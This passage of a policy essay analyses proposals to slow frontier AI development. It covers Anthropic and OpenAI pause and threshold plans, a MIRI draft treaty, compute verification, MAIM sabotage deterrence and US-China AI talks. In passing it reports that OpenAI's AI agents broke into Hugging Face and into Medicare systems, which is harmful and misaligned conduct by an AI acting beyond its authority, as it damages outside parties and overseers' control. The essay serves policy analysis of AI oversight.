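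According to the race models, a developer that pauses alone should fall behind. Both companies paused anyway, probably because their pauses were short and because a model that attacks outsiders also harms the company that made it. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By that estimate, a six-week delay uses up between a ninth and a quarter of the lead over China. A company might accept that once or twice without any agreement, but a six-month pause could end its lead.

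### The proposals of 30 November

On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law on frontier developers. They overlap with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework Anthropic published in June. According to The Decoder, the June framework would require a risk report at least every six months, notice of serious security incidents within 15 days and an independent evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. A rating and assignment system would stop companies from seeking out a lenient evaluator. The government could also block risky models.

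The November proposal reaches further into training and internal use:

- *Risk assessment.* Developers would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
- *Testing and audits.* Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
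- *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- *A speed limit on self-improvement.* Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
- *Pacing.* Developers could not train or deploy models above set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

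If Congress adopted the second principle, American officials could stop a training run without having to stretch export-control law.

A waiting period matters most if AI does most of the research. Suppose the latest model takes 30 days to develop the next one. A developer could then produce about twelve generations a year with no waiting period, about eight with Anthropic's 14-day period, and about three with a 90-day period. The real effect would be smaller, because older models could continue the research during the wait. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as safety work, since a method that makes a model easier to control may also make it more capable.

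For the fifth principle, Amodei considered limiting the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities but preferred thresholds based on what models can do. Better algorithms would not undermine such thresholds as they would a compute limit. However, someone would have to measure a model's abilities during training. Amodei leaves the threshold values to an agency such as CAISI.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal a few hours later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, even if it is well aligned, because people might be unable to control something they cannot understand. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The limits could rise as safeguards improve and human abilities grow. According to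 Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal builds on an essay Pachocki published eight days earlier. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A model that gives each correct next piece of text a one-in-eight probability has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight options. Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories calculate perplexity in ways that are hard to compare, and that the measure doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore stay within the threshold and still become much more capable. OpenAI has published its own results, but InfoCom reports that outsiders cannot verify them because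 they come from the company's internal code.

Publishing comparable measures of developers' progress also carries a risk, consistent with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race. A competitor that learns it is only slightly behind may cut its safety work. Developers still need these measures to enforce a pause, so they should agree on the pause before they reveal exactly who is ahead.

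Amodei's proposal is stronger than OpenAI's because it provides for someone to enforce it. OpenAI's proposal leaves open what governments should do and what happens to a company that crosses a threshold without permission. It does ask all leading developers to make the same commitment, which is a condition competitors could accept. OpenAI cites the September pause as a decision it had to make at "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards.

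Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further, with a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, because he wants the benefits of AI, believes companies can build it safely, and does not want authoritarian states to build it first.

A dispute over whether federal rules should override state laws may delay any of these proposals. In October someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. After criticism, one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it, including the part on overriding state laws. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, which states could exceed in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. The criticism may have influenced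 this wording, although Anthropic's June framework had already asked for only limited restrictions on the states.

### The case against taking the companies at their word

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it. The company was also preparing to sell shares, and a warning that its product could be dangerously powerful doubles as advertising. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but concludes that society should stop entrusting Amodei and the industry with so much power.

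A related objection is that slower progress would protect the leading companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that established companies can afford audits and lawyers while new ones cannot. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier developers, which partly answers this objection, but a start-up that reached the frontier would face all the requirements at once. The economist Alex Tabarrok, cited by UA.News, doubts that this looks like regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulation. He says capture usually takes years and happens out of public view, while the argument over AI is public and most people distrust the industry. His point weakens the charge that the proposal is a plot, though a sincere proposal can still benefit the company that makes it.

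Outsiders also have little means of checking Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. This is reasonable evidence that the delay is real, because companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors in a prospectus. But the November essay therefore presented as news something Anthropic had told investors five weeks earlier. The company's shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the essay, but this is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay, because a stock index was adding the shares that day, which forced some funds to buy them.

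Meanwhile, the companies kept selling new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. These releases are consistent with the delay in pretraining, since a developer can finish and sell existing models while it postpones the next one. They also show that slowing down had cost Anthropic little in current sales.

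Google's releases are stronger evidence for the sceptics. Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. Hassabis had endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay in September, but he attached no conditions that Google could break.

thezvi doubts that a law like Amodei's would change much. He supports required risk reports and tests but expects uncooperative companies to follow the law's wording and ignore its purpose. He says that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework for California's law and kept another for its real decisions. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, is concerned instead about the officials who could switch AI off. He argues that Amodei has written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning those officials.

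Some critics of the AI race think the proposals are far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if AI needed six more generations of self-improvement to reach a critical level, Anthropic's 14-day rule would delay that point by at most 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the essay but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, while the government tries to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would want American developers to resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead.

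## Agreements, inspection and threats between rival states

A state restrains an ally mainly by threatening to take away something the ally needs, such as military protection. It doesn't protect its rivals, so it has less to take away from them. The United States and China depend on each other for some goods, but if one cuts off supplies, the other can do the same. When Washington restricted China's access to rented computing power in November 2026, Beijing threatened countermeasures, and it has strong ones available. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China had only suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to expire that month.

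Rivals also have little reason to believe each other's promises. If two of them agree to limit AI training, each will want to inspect the other's data centres but will worry about what foreign inspectors might learn in its own.

### Transparency against security

Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states have rarely agreed to arms control mainly because the monitoring needed to show that neither side is cheating also shows each side where the other is weak. If assurance requires more monitoring than a state can safely allow, both sides keep arming, although both would save money by stopping. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the Cold War superpowers. They estimate that these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries.

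Iraq had some grounds for its fear. United Nations inspectors searched its military sites for years, and in 1999 the press reported that American intelligence had used the inspections to listen to Iraqi communications. The United States had bombed the country a few weeks before those reports.

The earlier example of a pause between two developers illustrates this trade-off. Each side got 3 if both paused and 2 if both raced, and the pause held only if the chance of detecting secret racing was above one half. Suppose each inspection has an independent 20 per cent chance of finding a secret project. Three inspections give a 49 per cent chance and four give 59 per cent, so the pause needs four. If each inspection also lowers the inspected side's payoff by 0.2 by exposing its secrets, four leave it with 2.2, which is still better than racing. If each lowers the payoff by 0.3, four leave it with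 1.8, and both sides will prefer to race. With a less intrusive method that lowered the payoff by only 0.15 per inspection, they could accept up to six.

AI makes the trade-off worse in two ways. First, inspectors might copy a model's weights, whereas inspectors counting missiles cannot take the missiles with them. Second, the same chips can run a chatbot and analyse military intelligence on the same day. AI also has the two features that, according to Vaynman and Volpe (2023) in *Dual Use Deception*, make arms control hardest: its military and civilian uses look alike, and it has spread widely through the economy and the armed forces.

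States can sometimes avoid the need for on-site inspections by limiting only what they can check from a distance. The Soviet-American agreement of 1972 limited missile launchers, which satellites could count. The nearest equivalent to a launcher in AI is a large data centre.

### When the state that is behind takes the risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between states to deploy a technology that may cause a disaster. A state that is behind may be able to win only by deploying the technology before it is safe. It takes that risk when it fears its rival's victory more than a disaster.

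A simplified version of the choice makes the condition clearer. Let winning be worth 1 to the lagging state and a disaster 0. Let d be the chance that its own early deployment ends in disaster, r the chance that its rival's deployment does, and v the value of living under a rival that has won safely. The lagging state deploys if

1 − d > (1 − r)v

With r = 0.1 and v = 0.8, waiting is worth 0.72, so the state deploys only if its own risk is below 28 per cent. If it expects the rival to use victory against it, v might be 0.3. Waiting is then worth 0.27, and the state will accept a risk of up to 73 per cent. The lagging state will also accept more risk if the leader is careless. With r = 0.4 and v = 0.8, it will accept up to 52 per cent, because waiting protects it less from a disaster.

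This complicates the case for slowing a rival by denying it chips. A state that has fallen far enough behind may be unable to gamble at all, but one that is only somewhat behind, and has just watched its rival try to hold it back, will probably see losing as worse and accept more risk to avoid it.

### A draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues at MIRI set out a treaty article by article. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they want states to prevent its creation until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades.

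The United States and China would lead the coalition. They would be the first members of an executive council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of a technical body that runs the agreement from day to day. The treaty sorts training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The developer submits its code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site |
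| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 existing models had passed the upper limit, though people could keep using them. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit compute.

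*Chips.* Within 120 days, each member would find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, and place it in a declared and monitored facility. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. The threshold follows from the training limits, since 16 H100s running at a realistic speed need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory, and any transfer would need its approval.

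Members would prohibit or monitor research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, allows training outside monitored sites, or produces better AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that such bans are normally a bad idea, but they include one because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. With a limit on compute alone, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

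Members would not sell AI chips or the machines that make them to countries outside the treaty. A country that joined could keep and buy chips under supervision, which gives countries a real reason to join. If sanctions and diplomacy failed to stop a dangerous project, any member could take "protective actions", from cyber operations to military strikes. These would have to be a proportionate last resort, and the state taking them would have to explain its purpose publicly and say when it would stop. Members would promise not to retaliate against one another for such actions, but a non-member would not be bound by that promise and might well retaliate.

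Under the draft agreement, a member may leave with 12 months' notice, but must first give up its large computing clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. The draft demands this because North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A government determined to leave is unlikely to comply, so the clause would depend on the threat of force.

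A weakness of the draft treaty is that the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Any member can ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host must open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval, but the council decides by consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it. The draft partly makes up for this weakness by letting both powers run their own intelligence operations and by giving them everything the technical body learns. Either could still discover a violation, but it would have to confront the other without an inspector's report.

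Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this treaty does not exist. They also say it would forgo some benefits of better AI, give up the American lead in AI, leak some secrets, and create powers that a government could abuse. They think a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify all of this. Readers who think the risk is much smaller, or who expect researchers to solve the safety problem in a few years, will find decades of research bans hard to accept.

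Their claim that the plan would work also assumes 2025 technology. They warn that once AI can do much of AI research, controlling training will not be enough, and inspectors will also have to monitor what existing models do. If Amodei is right that AI already helps to build its successors, a treaty signed in 2027 would need more intrusive checks than the draft describes.

### What inspectors could find

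Inspectors have to make sure that a country has declared all its large clusters and, separately, check what the declared clusters are doing.

The most important factor in the first job is the data centre's size. Scher and colleagues think one with 100,000 H100s is very hard to hide because of its buildings and power demand. They think intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. At the rate assumed earlier for a working H100, 1,000 of them would reach the draft treaty's upper limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a month. Satellites are therefore not enough to police that limit, and states would also need sales records, customs data and people willing to talk.

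At a declared site, inspectors can most easily confirm that the chips are off. If the chips are running, inspectors can measure power, heat and network traffic. Training currently moves far more data between chips than serving a finished model does, so an operator could connect the chips to allow ordinary serving but not large training runs. Inspectors can also ask the operator to declare what it computed, then rerun samples of the work to check whether the results match.

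Two reports from 2025 examine what such checks could achieve. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers: security features built into the chips, two kinds of separate monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Together they could eventually let states verify compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. Many of the devices do not exist yet or have never been seriously tested. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that states have strong reasons to cheat and that the checks must give very high confidence while leaking very little information. It also identifies a good deal of engineering work still to be done.

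The 2026 reports by Ansari and Barnett are less hopeful about checking how a state uses its models.

| Method | What it can detect | How far a state could rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Large data centres | High confidence for the largest sites, little for small ones |
| Production and sales records | New chips and their buyers | Good for future chips, weaker for those already sold |
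| Inspectors and cameras on site | Missing chips, chips in use during a shutdown | High |
| Power, heat and network measurements | Signs of large-scale training | Moderate, and untested in a treaty |
| Running declared work again | False declarations | Potentially high, if inspectors get enough access |
| Security features in chips | Location, forbidden types of work | Low for now. Scher and colleagues expected robust versions to take two to five years |
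| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and their purpose | Impossible to predict in any one case |

Checking research is the hardest part because a small team using ordinary computers leaves little for satellites to detect. But few people have the skills, which helps. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Both powers could interview them, keep track of where they work, and offer asylum to anyone who reports a violation. They could also pay researchers to do other work. From 1994, an international centre funded peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists so that they would not sell their knowledge.

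Several weak methods of detecting a secret cluster can add up to a fairly strong one. Suppose that in any year satellites and other intelligence have a 30 per cent chance of exposing the cluster, sales records have a 30 per cent chance, and whistleblowers have a 20 per cent chance. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one method succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 61 per cent in one year and about 85 per cent over two. Those odds might deter a government that cares about its reputation from cheating, but they would not satisfy a government that thinks a rival's single undetected project could decide the future. A training run needs only a few months, so it could finish before anyone detects it.

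A state today could be quite confident that a rival was not running a frontier-sized project in a known data centre, and moderately confident that the rival had no large secret site. It would have to take much of the rest on trust.

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

A state that cannot get an agreement may try threats instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It argues that a state has good reason to stop the AI project of a rival that is close to superintelligence, because the project threatens the state's survival whether or not the rival keeps control of the system. The rival may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control, and everyone is in danger if it doesn't.

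Under this strategy, states spy on each other's most advanced AI projects. If one state makes a bid for sole dominance, a rival warns it and then begins covert sabotage. If that fails, the rival moves to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. A government that expects this will see no point in making the bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that the major powers are already roughly in this position, because AI projects are fragile and spies are capable. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on the order of escalation, building data centres away from cities, and allowing some inspection. Alongside deterrence, they propose keeping chips and dangerous models away from terrorists.

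The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, and in both cases a state holds back because a rival can make its gain worthless. But nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an obvious attack, while MAIM threatens sabotage before any harm has occurred, based on an intelligence estimate. Sabotage may also fail or delay a project by only a few months, whereas a nuclear power can be almost certain that its retaliation would be devastating.

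Attacks on unfinished nuclear programmes are a closer match, and their record is mixed. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) concludes that the attack made Iraqi leaders more determined to get the bomb and pushed the work into secrecy. The Stuxnet program, discovered in 2010, sabotaged Iranian centrifuges and delayed enrichment but did not end it, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

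Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that states see too little of each other's AI projects to know when to act. A breakthrough in algorithms leaves no visible trace, and a company may not itself know how capable its next model will be. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the projects that matter need enormous data centres and many employees, and that AI companies are poor at keeping secrets from foreign intelligence. They make a convincing case that states can detect a project, but a much weaker one that states can tell how close it is to a breakthrough.

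Uncertainty about a rival's progress is dangerous when real threats are rare, because most alarms may then be false. Suppose that in a given year there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival's project is about to become decisive. Intelligence agencies raise an alarm in 90 per cent of such cases, but also in 10 per cent of harmless ones. The chance of a correct alarm that year is then 4.5 per cent and the chance of a false one is 9.5 per cent, so only about one alarm in three is correct. A government that acted on every alarm would usually be attacking a project that posed no immediate threat.

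*Thresholds.* Both sides need to know what would provoke an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the original proposal does not set a line clear and early enough for a rival to monitor and act on in time. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing it at AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves, with each generation building the next. They add that deterrence can work even if the line is somewhat vague, as it did in the Cold War, and that governments can clarify the line through talks. But automation arrives gradually. If AI does a quarter of a company's research this year and half next year, two honest governments could easily disagree about whether the company has crossed the line.

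*Escalation.* Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the research organisation RAND warn in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that the strategy could cause the conflict it is meant to prevent. A state whose data centre stops working may retaliate against a different target or blame the wrong country. Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that frightened states will consider sabotage with or without a published theory, so an agreed order of escalation is safer than improvisation. They also stress that the first steps fall well short of military strikes.

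This reply fairly describes how states behave, but it does not make the threat a dependable restraint. A government that fears sabotage will protect and conceal its projects, which makes inspection harder and false alarms more likely. The strategy is most useful as a reason to negotiate, because two powers that each believe the other could ruin its largest project have something to gain from a limit they can check.

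Wang has since put more weight on developers changing course. In an essay published on 22 November 2026, he wrote that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over systems a thousand times smarter than people, VOA reports. He called on researchers to leave the "default path", which the company where he runs AI is still following.

### Reassurance from the leader

In the model of the lagging state, a threat does not change v, the value of living under a rival that has won, but the leader can raise v. If v rises from 0.3 to 0.6, with r still at 0.1, the greatest risk that the lagging state will accept falls from 73 to 46 per cent. Patell and Guest take this approach and ask how a leading state could reassure the others.

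A leading state's promise not to abuse its lead has little credibility on its own, because the state will be freest to break it once the system works. The state has to take steps in advance that others can see and that would be hard to undo. It could let foreign experts check the safety tests of its most capable models, which would help address the fear that it will lose control of its AI. To address the fear that it will dominate others, it could accept limits on military use, guarantee other countries access to its models, or place part of its computing power in countries that could switch it off.

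Each of these measures has drawbacks. Computing power abroad is easier to steal or seize, and access to a model helps a rival catch up. Cutting off that access even once, as Washington did to its allies in June 2026, can also undo much of the trust. Reassurance is probably easiest to offer early, while the lead is still small and the leader can be generous with rights that it does not yet badly want.

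Stafford and Trager propose a more direct exchange in *The IAEA Solution* (2022). The leader shares some of its knowledge, and in return the states trailing it stop racing. The proposal is based on the nuclear bargain, in which countries that renounce nuclear weapons get help with civil nuclear power and accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). This bargain is harder to copy in AI because the knowledge that makes a useful model is largely the same as the knowledge that makes a dangerous one.

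### Coalitions of weaker states

Most countries have no frontier AI developer but would still suffer from an accident. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single international laboratory, highly secure and focused on safety, to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits. This would give weaker states a stake in the result, but the leading powers would first have to give up their own projects.

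*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, proposes that a group of middle powers act without waiting for the superpowers. Members would restrict dangerous research at home, check each other's compliance, and put joint economic pressure on any country that continued the research, including a superpower. The pressure would grow as more states joined.

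Such a coalition would have some leverage if countries that supply the chip industry, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, joined, though all three depend on the United States for defence. China also has its own developers and a growing chip industry, and would gain from a dispute that held back only American companies. Middle powers are therefore more likely to win modest demands, such as prompt notice of incidents that affect them, than to stop a superpower's training run.

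Scher and colleagues begin with the two strongest countries for this reason. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without worldwide enforcement, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Weaker states would then matter because a project might reappear there.

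### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed mostly to talk. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. He kept chip export controls out of the proposal. The US government wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers, according to Sedensky (2026) in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*.

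Trump and Xi accepted the idea at their summit in Washington a few days later. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a White House fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, due to meet by November, and a communication channel for incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes a similar account from the Chinese foreign ministry. Neither government said what counts as an incident. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), they also have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

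The channel could still be valuable. If AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power grid, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was under attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, notes that it is unclear how either side would now convince the other that such a breach was not an attack. But a timely warning would depend on the company, and OpenAI was slow both to discover the Medicare breach and to report it to Australia.

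In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the next round to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its new limits on rented chips. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

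The meeting produced little that anyone could inspect. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out that the Chinese ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. Even the September channel looked less certain, since The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports only an agreement in principle to explore a way for the two countries to notify each other.

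The next day, Bessent said on American television that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA found that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Bessent also described its scope inconsistently, once as "any military decisions" and once as major military operations. A drone that chooses its own target might violate the first version but comply with the second. Neither government has explained how it would check the other's command systems, which are among the last things either would let a foreign inspector see.

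None of these arrangements between Trump and Xi limits the training of any AI model. They do not cap compute, require safety tests before internal use or release, or restrict open weights. They also give neither country inspection rights and set no penalty for a breach.

### Why neither government will slow down

The American government gives two reasons. The first is that regulation would destroy the technology's potential, as Trump argued in Shenzhen. He opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it, VOA reports, though he also called for care over its "bad elements". The second reason is the rivalry. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. In November, Bessent argued that a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models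 that he said attackers were already using, AsiaOne reports.

China's stated position puts more weight on joint rules. In July 2026 Xi called for shared governance and technical standards, according to EconoTimes. But China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative also says that all countries, whatever their size or political system, should have an equal right to develop and use AI, and it opposes attempts to obstruct others through technological monopolies. From that point of view, a slowdown proposed by the country that restricts China's access to chips looks like another attempt at obstruction.

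Any limit would have to deal with the conflict between these reasons. An equal ceiling on both countries would erase much of the American lead, as Scher and colleagues admit of their own plan. Freezing each country where it stands would preserve the lead, so China would have no reason to sign. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the lead makes him more willing to hold talks, but Chan thought an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

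Scher and colleagues outline a slower route to their treaty. The agreements of 2026 fit roughly into its first stage, of declarations and early exchanges of information. In the second stage, each country would confidentially tell the other about its most consequential systems and data centres, and give notice before a very large training run. Giving this notice would not make either side lose its lead, and would not require foreign inspectors. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but neither government has said it will propose such notice.
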